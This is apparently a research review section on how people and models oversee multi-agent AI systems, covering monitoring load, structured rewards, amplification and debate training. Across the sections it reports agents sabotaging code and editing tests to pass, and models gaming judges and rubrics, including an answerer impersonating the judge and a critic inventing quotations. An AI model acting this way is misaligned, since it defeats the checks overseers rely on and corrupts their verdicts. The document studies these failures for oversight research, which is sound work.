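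### How developers cope with several coding agents

In practice, developers don't read everything. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Most ran two to four at a time, most commonly three. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents added work. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed an immediate response.

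Long and colleagues gave 16 developers short coding tasks with and without a supervision tool. The tool planned which tasks could run at the same time, summarised each agent's log and highlighted agents that needed attention. With it, participants finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at the busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool made it easier to keep several agents working, but these results don't show that it made the agents' work easier to check.

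Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large company. These developers rarely watched agents while they worked and did most of their checking afterwards. To save time, they often

- treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done
- took passing tests as proof that the code was correct
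- skimmed the output and the agent's explanations
- trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

When an agent fixed a mistake, the people overseeing it had to review its work again because the fix might have changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not compare different numbers of agents, so their interviews can't show whether people rely on these shortcuts more as agents are added.

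The shortcuts are reasonable for honest mistakes, but the shortcut about passing tests would not catch the misconduct in Wu and colleagues' experiment, because the teammate had edited the tests. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

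### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review their actions. Reviewers begin to trust automated outputs and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skills the job requires. This can all happen well before anything visibly goes wrong.

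Studies of automation support these mechanisms, but Reid and colleagues don't estimate how many agents it takes to reach a reviewer's limit. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* found no system whose designers had measured how the operator's mental load changes with team size.

Saturation is easy to overlook because an overseer's recorded coverage can rise while her chance of catching a violation falls. Suppose she reads four of sixteen pieces of work carefully and spots 90% of the violations in them. By the inspection formula, she catches a given violation with probability 4/16 × 0.9, or 22.5%. If she instead skims all sixteen and spots only 20% of violations, her coverage rises from a quarter of the work to all of it, but the probability falls to 20%.

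Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person's review load. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers. They also recommend planting known errors in the work and comparing how many reviewers catch under normal load with how many they catch when they have enough time. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the penalty needed for sixteen agents and four inspections rises from 4g to about 6.7g. This estimate is rough because there are so few planted errors, and it applies only to violations that resemble them.

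When the overseer's verdicts also serve as rewards, saturation can affect what the agents learn. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces degraded oversight. If tired reviewers approve anything that looks tidy, agents could learn the same trick that the small Qwen model learned from its judge.

### Models as live supervisors

Models read much faster than people, and a principal can give every worker its own supervisor. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well this works for one worker at a time. The workers were small models that handled refunds, product recalls and stock corrections for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor saw the whole run so far and either let the action go ahead or replaced it. It could step in only once per run and didn't know whether the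 run would fail.

To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state when the supervisor intervened, then let the worker continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from the worker's original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention, so supervisors got no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway. The test used 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones.

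| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Gain in success rate on failing runs | False alarms in good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

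The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run and rarely in good ones, but they raised the success rate by less than half. Recognising a failing run was easier than correcting it with a single action.

Sol's corrections to the same 62 runs raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw each complete run and knew that it had failed, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the worker read a document or an order, but the worker could still repeat its mistake afterward. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between them. Sol was also one of the two models that opened every log in Wu and colleagues' main test, so a model that inspects finished work thoroughly isn't necessarily the best live supervisor.

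The intervals around these scores extend about ten points either way, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one worker model. The workers also made honest mistakes and didn't try to hide anything.

Each supervisor watched a single worker, so the experiment can't show how supervision changes with the number of agents, but it does give a rough idea of how many tokens (short pieces of text) supervision takes. DeepSeek wrote about 79,000 tokens per run, and Sol about 8,600. Giving each of sixteen workers its own DeepSeek supervisor would take about 1.3 million tokens for one run each. This total grows only in proportion to the number of workers, so a principal may be able to inspect every worker.

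Separate supervisors could still miss problems that arise between workers. Reid and colleagues point out that the planning behind a team's decision may be spread across several agents and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it.

### Why steady output doesn't show steady oversight

One experiment used far more than sixteen agents and found no decline in output quality. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran 6,000 tasks with teams of 64 to 256 agents, all built on GPT-4.1-mini. Average quality was 0.964 out of 1 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, and the differences between team sizes were not statistically significant (p = 0.61).

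Another language model assigned these scores based on the team's final output. It had one result to read regardless of team size, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could keep track of what 256 agents were doing. At that size, about 45% of the agents sat out, leaving roughly 140 at work.

The tasks also came from the easiest of four levels, where scores were already close to the maximum. On the hardest level, teams of 32 and 64 agents averaged only 0.61. Dochkina lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation because the judge might have biases, such as favouring long answers. A judge with a constant bias would give steady scores even to work that was wrong.

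A researcher could test oversight at this scale by planting a violation in one agent's work and recording whether the overseer reports it. An overseer who inspected four of 256 agents at random would find the violation 1.6% of the time, and the team's final output might score 0.967 whether or not the overseer found it.

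## Splitting the work into parts a supervisor can judge

An overseer who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge parts of it. With structured feedback, she scores steps, sub-tasks or separate criteria instead of giving one overall score. This can make each judgement easier and give the workers more information about what went wrong, but it usually takes more judgements.

### Outcomes, steps and criteria

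*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off, for models that learn to reason, between outcome scores, which rate only the final result, and step scores. A check of the final answer is hard to hack if the checker is trustworthy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. Step scores give more precise guidance, but they usually come from another trained model, which may be biased and open to reward hacking.

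Outcome scores also become less informative as the work gets longer. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models a process in which every later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so the information that the outcome carries about a step shrinks by a factor η for each step that follows. With n attempts to learn from, the outcome can reveal the quality of a step only if it lies within about

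ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end, where Δ² measures the strength of the signal. For 10,000 attempts, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is 47 steps. Ten times as many attempts would extend it only to 61. If sixteen agents took five steps each, one after another, the first agent's work would lie at least 75 steps from the end. Emadi proves that the number of intermediate checks then has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process. The theorem depends on the blurring, though. Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues (2025) found outcome and step feedback equivalent, up to a polynomial factor in the data they require, under more standard assumptions.

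Step scores have worked substantially better than outcome scores, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to do without them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to mark every step and predict whether the final answer is right, but rewards it only for the prediction. The judge learns to mark steps well to the extent that good predictions require it.

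A rubric splits the judgement by criterion. In the method that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, a judge reads the work once and decides whether it meets each of K criteria (s = 1) or not (s = 0). Each criterion has a weight w, and the reward is

(w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

The next table compares how much a supervisor must read to give each kind of feedback. It assumes that every agent takes five actions of 200 words each and writes 200 words of a final report.

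| Feedback | Verdicts, 3 agents | Words to read, 3 agents | Verdicts, 16 agents | Words to read, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 1 | 600 | 1 | 3,200 |
| Rubric with 20 criteria | 20 | 600 | 20 | 3,200 |
| Step scores without context | 15 | 3,000 | 80 | 16,000 |
| Step scores with all earlier actions as context | 15 | 24,000 | 80 | 648,000 |

The amount of reading in the last row grows roughly with the square of the team size, as with replays for credit assignment. A person can remember earlier actions, but a model that scores each action in a separate call has to read them again. Outcome scores and rubrics require much less reading because the judge sees only the final report. But that judge would miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the report, such as the deleted log entries in Wu and colleagues' test.

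### What happens when agents train on structured feedback

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, trained teams of three agents using a score for every action. A "coach" model read the agent's role, input, action and any tool output, then scored the action from 0 to 10. This lets the coach trace some faults to their source. For example, if an agent can't find a file that an earlier agent should have saved, the earlier agent gets the low score.

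A team built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49% to 67% on problems from a mathematics competition. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the 67% is the best score among several checkpoints tested on the same 30 problems. On data-science tasks, success at classification rose from 44% to 56% and then fell back to 44%, while success at regression (predicting a number) stayed high. The coach had scored regression tasks 0.5 to 1.8 points higher, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this. Scores for single actions therefore seem open to gaming, as separate grades for each agent are. This conclusion is tentative because there were only six test tasks. The experiment also didn't vary the size of the team.

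Agents can game rubrics too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90% of the rubric's weight was for including particular statements. After training, the model's answers were more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

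Adding criteria to a reward can also make a model worse at the main task. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) trained a small model on school mathematics. The model solved 40% of the test problems after training on a reward for correct answers and proper formatting, but only 28% when the reward also counted qualities such as fluency and signs of step-by-step reasoning. Each figure comes from one training run and 100 problems, so this is weak evidence.

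### Passing feedback up a hierarchy

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that hierarchies of agents could help with oversight. An agent would delegate to sub-agents, who could delegate in turn, and reward them for completing their parts. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) proves that a version of this works when a person can judge only outputs below a certain size.

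In the model, a high-level policy sets H_h sub-goals, one after another, and low-level policies spend H_l steps on each. The whole task takes H_h × H_l steps, but the person can reliably judge at most max(H_h, H_l) of them at a time. For example, if the task is to write an essay with 10 arguments of 200 words each, the person can judge the outline or a single argument, but not all 2,000 words at once.

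A low-level policy has to write its passage well and also end it where the next passage can begin. If it earned rewards only for good writing, it might produce an eloquent digression that ruins the rest of the essay. Yan and Lipton therefore give it the reward

r(s′, a′) + κ × 1(the last step reaches the sub-goal)

where r is the ordinary reward for action a′ in state s′, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The bonus is κ = max(2H_hH_l, C), with C large enough that the best policy always reaches the sub-goal. Since r is at most 1 per step, good writing can earn at most 2,000 over the whole essay, while κ is at least 4,000. Good writing can't make up for missing a sub-goal. The high-level policy can then plan as if every passage will end where it should.

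If the person gives numerical ratings, she only has to rate the passages. The high-level policy's reward for each sub-goal is the total rating of the passage that follows. Over many essays, the total shortfall from the best policy with these sub-goals is at most, up to logarithmic factors,

Σ [R(N) + H_hH_l√N]

The sum runs over the different sub-tasks, N is the number of times each one came up, and R(N) bounds the shortfall within it. Shortfalls on the parts add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning algorithm, the bound on the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of essays, so four times as many essays halve the bound on the average shortfall. Sub-tasks with the same structure share one term, so more sub-tasks of the same kind add less to the total than new kinds do.

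Comparisons carry less information. If the person only says which of two versions of a passage is better, she can find the best version of each argument but never learns which argument is worth including. Yan and Lipton prove that no number of such comparisons is always enough, so she may also have to compare outlines. She can do this in two ways:

- She judges each outline as if the low-level policies would carry it out perfectly. The error then shrinks at the rate N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2), where N_l and N_h are the numbers of passage and outline comparisons.
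- She judges it by how well the current low-level policies would carry it out. The rate improves to N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2), but she has to keep track of what those policies can do.

Halving the first term takes 16 times as many passage comparisons under the first method and 4 times as many under the second.

These guarantees are theorems about an idealised supervisor. They also assume that someone has already chosen reachable sub-goals, and the final policy is only as good as those sub-goals allow. The hierarchy splits the work into pieces small enough for the supervisor to judge, but it doesn't give her more time. With numerical ratings, she still reads every passage of every training essay, so if sixteen workers each write a passage, she has sixteen passages to rate.

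### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from experts' statements about which answers are wrong.

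Each question has K possible answers, one for each field. The principal picks an expert at random and asks whether the answer lies in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, she has the correct answer. If the expert says no, she has a weak label, which rules out one wrong answer. A correct AI answer never matches a ruled-out option, while a wrong one matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of weak labels that the AI's answers avoid, an unbiased estimate of its accuracy is

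A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Weak labels are noisier than correct answers. To match the precision of one correct answer, the principal needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

weak labels. That is about 4 for four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 for sixteen options and an accuracy of 20%. Splitting expertise into more fields therefore makes each statement less informative.

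Yin and colleagues tested the estimator mainly on GPT-5-nano. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the model's accuracy on the full set was 78.0%. Estimates from 300 weak labels averaged 77.0% but varied widely across three runs (standard deviation 12.5 points). Combining weak labels with 300 correct answers, with more weight on the more precise source, gave 78.0% and cut the standard deviation to 1.6 points. The method did worse on a set of 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where weak labels alone put the accuracy at 11%, compared with 19% from correct answers.

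Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to score candidate agent designs in two automatic search programs, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions.

In these experiments, Yin and colleagues generated the weak labels from the known answers instead of asking experts, so every label was correct. The formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1, so with 16 fields, expert mistakes that shift q by one percentage point would shift the estimated accuracy by 15 points. The method can measure a system's accuracy, but it is poor at catching individual mistakes. With 16 fields, one expert's "no" exposes a particular wrong answer only one time in 15.

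### Amplification

Yan and Lipton's person and Yin and colleagues' experts receive no help from AI. Amplification adds agents on the supervisor's side. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training loop in which a person works with copies of the model she is training:

1. She takes a hard question and splits off a sub-question that would help her answer it.
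2. A copy of the model answers the sub-question. She repeats this several times and can use earlier answers to choose the next sub-question.
3. She combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The loop starts again with copies of the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, and it learns only from questions that the person can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to help with slightly harder ones. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to a hard question, because the person and several copies of the model together only have to do better than one copy alone. Recursive reward modelling uses a similar idea to score work, while debate leaves the sub-questions to agents that defend fixed answers.

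One experiment used a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position. The model had to give an item's position after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find the position after 12 applications, the supervisor asks the model where the item is after 6, then where an item starting from there would be after 6 more. The supervisor can work out two or three applications without the model's help. Each further stage of learning doubles the number of applications the model can handle, so five stages cover all 63.

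Across five such tasks, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A second model learned to imitate the splitting and produced the training data, which kept the supervisor's workload low. But the supervisor was a hand-written algorithm, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions this way.

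### How errors add up

Suppose a supervisor splits a question into three parts, her assistants split each part into three, and their assistants do the same. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls, and the supervisor reads only three of the answers. If each call has an independent 1% chance of error, the probability that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

The table extends this to other depths. Its last two columns apply two remedies, redundancy and checks that stop errors from spreading.

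| Depth | Calls | Every call right | Every vote right | Top answer right if a fifth of errors spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 99.96% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 364 | 3% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

For the voting column, several agents answer each part until one answer leads by k votes, here two. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show that if each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

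1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

For p = 0.99 and k = 2, this is 99.99%. Voting takes about two answers per part on average, so the tree grows from 40 calls to about 82. The lead needed for a given overall reliability grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini solved it without an error. The system used a separate call for each vote on each move and accepted a move only when it led by three votes. It also discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, because these often came with errors that several votes shared. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

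Voting fails when the agents tend to make the same mistake. If the model consistently misunderstands one part in a thousand, no number of votes corrects those parts, and a tree of 40 calls can't be entirely right more than 96% of the time. The puzzle also suited this method unusually well, because the prompt described the full strategy, each part was a single move, and software could tell whether two answers matched.

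The other remedy relies on wrong sub-answers not always making the final answer wrong. In the 2018 experiments, the supervisor returned a question mark when sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, which kept some errors from reaching the next level as if they were facts. In the last column of the table, each wrong sub-answer is assumed to have a one-in-five chance of spoiling the answer above it. The error rate at the top then levels off at about 2.4% as the tree gets deeper. In this simple model, the error rate stays low as long as clearly fewer than one in three errors spread. With ten-way splitting, the threshold would be one in ten.

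### Work that doesn't split

Many tasks have no obvious division into easier parts. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than solving the problem whole, but argue that even a 10% improvement over a single copy of the model gives it something to learn from. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points to a more basic difficulty. Some parts of a research question still call for judgements on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI system is scheming. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

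Splitting can also waste effort on problems a model can already solve. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared methods on school mathematics. Planning and then carrying out each part separately took about five calls and six times as many tokens as reasoning in a single call. Its accuracy was 92.3%, versus 93.2% for the single call.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with human supervisors. GPT-5-mini split the questions it was least sure of into about nine parts each and answered the parts. People answered the parts it was least confident about, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on a very hard academic exam and 10 on factual questions that required a search. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions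 and didn't change on three tests of detecting deception.

These figures are rough, because the test covered only 122 questions from eight sources and the participants weren't experts. People answered just 0.5% of the parts in the questions about long texts, so they could not have contributed much to the largest gain. Over the full set of 952 questions, the best combination of this method with the model's own answers scored 69.2%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

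The deception tests show that splitting a task can lose the original question. When a conversation was about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the human answers couldn't help. Managers in Shen and colleagues' teams similarly lost ethical constraints when they divided up the work. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to preserve the original question when it splits the task, but they haven't tested this.

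## Debate between agents before a judge

In amplification, someone has to split a question sensibly before knowing where the mistake is. In debate, an opponent looks for the weakest point in an answer so that the judge can concentrate on it.

### An opponent as part of the reward

Debate is a way of setting rewards. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind, an answerer writes a solution, a critic objects to it, and a judge votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If r is the share of votes for the answer, then

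answerer's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes favor the answerer, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Apart from small penalties, the two rewards add up to 1, so the critic gains what the answerer loses.

The critic gets the same reward for a false objection that the judge believes as for a true one. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and after training they keep only the answerer's first response. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

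The answerer's incentive to be right depends on how much better right answers do than wrong ones. Suppose right answers win 70% of the votes and wrong answers win 30%, so the incentive is the difference, 0.4. A critic that lowers both shares by 20 points leaves this incentive unchanged, but a critic that lowers only the right answers' share, to 30%, removes it. When the critic fools the judge in this way, the over-reward gap can turn negative, because correct work goes unrewarded.

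### How a short argument can settle a long question

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between agents before a judge in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare everything about the two places, because each reply narrows the dispute. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting.

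"AI safety via debate" also proves a theorem about an idealised debate whose judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If it checks a solution that one agent proposes, it can answer questions in the larger class NP. If it judges a debate whose number of turns grows polynomially with the question's length, it can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP, and includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

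Suppose Alice claims in a debate that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are actually 172. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and if her two counts add up to 173, at least one is false. Her opponent, Bob, points to a false one, and Alice must then split that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. A debate follows only the branch the opponent chooses, whereas an amplification tree would work through all of them.

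The theorem assumes optimal play. If Bob identified the false half only 90% of the time, he would get through all ten splits with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and Alice's lie would usually win. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal.

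In the theorem, the extra power comes from extra turns. There are two agents however hard the question is.

### Training a model to debate

For years, most experiments with debates between models did not train the models on the outcome. One exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used questions with two possible answers and often assigned a debater the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues instead let the answerer write its own solution.

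The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The same model learned both to answer and to criticise, with a different prompt for each role and roughly half of each training batch devoted to each. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained directly on them.

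| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The improvement is only two percentage points, based on three runs with the judge alone and four with debate. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

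Debate made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The answerer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (the MCC) stayed stable for much longer. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

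Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up reward hacking. Requiring the answerer to write short numbered steps, which should have made the work easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The results suggest that a model's tricks for convincing a judge transfer to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill does. This may be because the judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

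In another test, the researchers instructed the answerer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was about the same as in training without the instruction. An instruction is easier to override than a goal that a model has acquired in training, so this is a mild test of whether debate can correct a dishonest model.

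### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. When this judge worked alone, the answerer quickly fooled it. Adding a critic helped, and letting the answerer reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the answerer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge with only a critic. In preliminary tests, adding the reply did not help the stronger judge.

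The arguments were often poor. The critic bluffed before the weakened judge, invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the answerer had misread the problem. The answerer replied with capital letters and accusations. Even so, when the judge saw a reply, it paid more attention to mathematical details and its verdicts improved.

### When the critic fools the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may leave the critic too little space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

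Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic with an incentive to be truthful would do better by training critics on fixed solutions, using the correct answers. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one that had to bring the judge to the right verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change. Debate can help a judge that has overlooked a fault, but it helps much less if the judge sees the fault and doesn't give it enough weight.

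Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that exploitation worsened. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the answerer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The dataset was easier than the one Kenton and colleagues used. Before training, the model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge was accurate on them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, with more room to improve at both solving and criticising.

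These differences could matter because a critic that faces mostly correct answers has few real faults to report, so it can increase its reward mainly by raising false objections. The word limits may also explain part of the contrast, since Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated the game without them. No experiment has tested either explanation by changing one feature at a time.

The answerer's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic lowers the rate at which the judge accepts right answers from 70% to 40%, and wrong answers from 30% to 10%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but being right still raises the answerer's expected reward by 0.3, so the answerer still learns. A principal who keeps only the answerer after training may tolerate this, but not one who also relies on the judge's verdicts.

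### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the answerer argues for its own solution without an opponent. They tested both on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, and did no training. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a measure of the judge's accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and how often the judge checked the arguments for itself when it reached the right verdict.

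| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

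The last two changes are not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of general ability, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

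Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. Later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict, which was the same with and without them 94% to 99% of the time.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied training more cheaply in 2026 by selecting among samples. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers then calculated which solution would win if the answerer could draw n of them at random and submit the one that the judge scored highest. If k is a solution's rank among N, counting up from the worst, the probability that it wins is

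(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

If there are 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time with ten draws and 2% with one. Drawing more solutions therefore selects more strongly for what the judge prefers, without any change to the model.

On programming problems, this pressure lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, and adding a critic reversed the effect. A critic also reduced judge hacking on proofs written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Letting the answerer reply improved accuracy on the programming problems and on puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Giving the answerer extra thinking time didn't produce the same gains as debate on programming or puzzles, but it worked better than debate on Lean.

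Selecting the strongest critiques added almost nothing to the benefit of an ordinary critic. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a critic not trained alongside the answerer was no better than no critic. One possible reason is that Arcadia Alignment's method can only choose among outputs the model already writes, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can discover new tricks that a fixed critic can't learn to expose. The main experiment also covered only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit from stronger critiques.

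The cost of this method grows quickly with the number of turns. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one problem took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. Ordinary training doesn't have to explore every branch, but each extra turn still adds text for the model to write and the judge to read.

### More agents in a discussion

These debate experiments add a role or a turn but keep two players. Irving and colleagues discuss versions with more agents, but none of the training experiments above tried one. Elasky and colleagues came closest when they gave the judge a second consultant on the programming tasks. This consultant also advocated for an answer, so the judge had more to read but no independent check. Adding the consultant doubled the computation but didn't close the gap with debate.

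Many papers vary the number of "debaters", but the agents are usually in a cooperative discussion rather than a debate before a judge. They answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote or another rule then picks the final answer. No agent earns a reward for exposing another's mistake.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) measured the accuracy of such discussions on two sets of mathematics problems, using a small Llama model for MATH and a small Qwen model for MathVista, which includes images.

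| Agents | MATH | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 70.2% |

Accuracy rose by about three points from two agents to six, though not steadily. More rounds of discussion brought little benefit. The benchmark also included an adversarial method, but tested it with only one number of agents because its design requires a fixed number.

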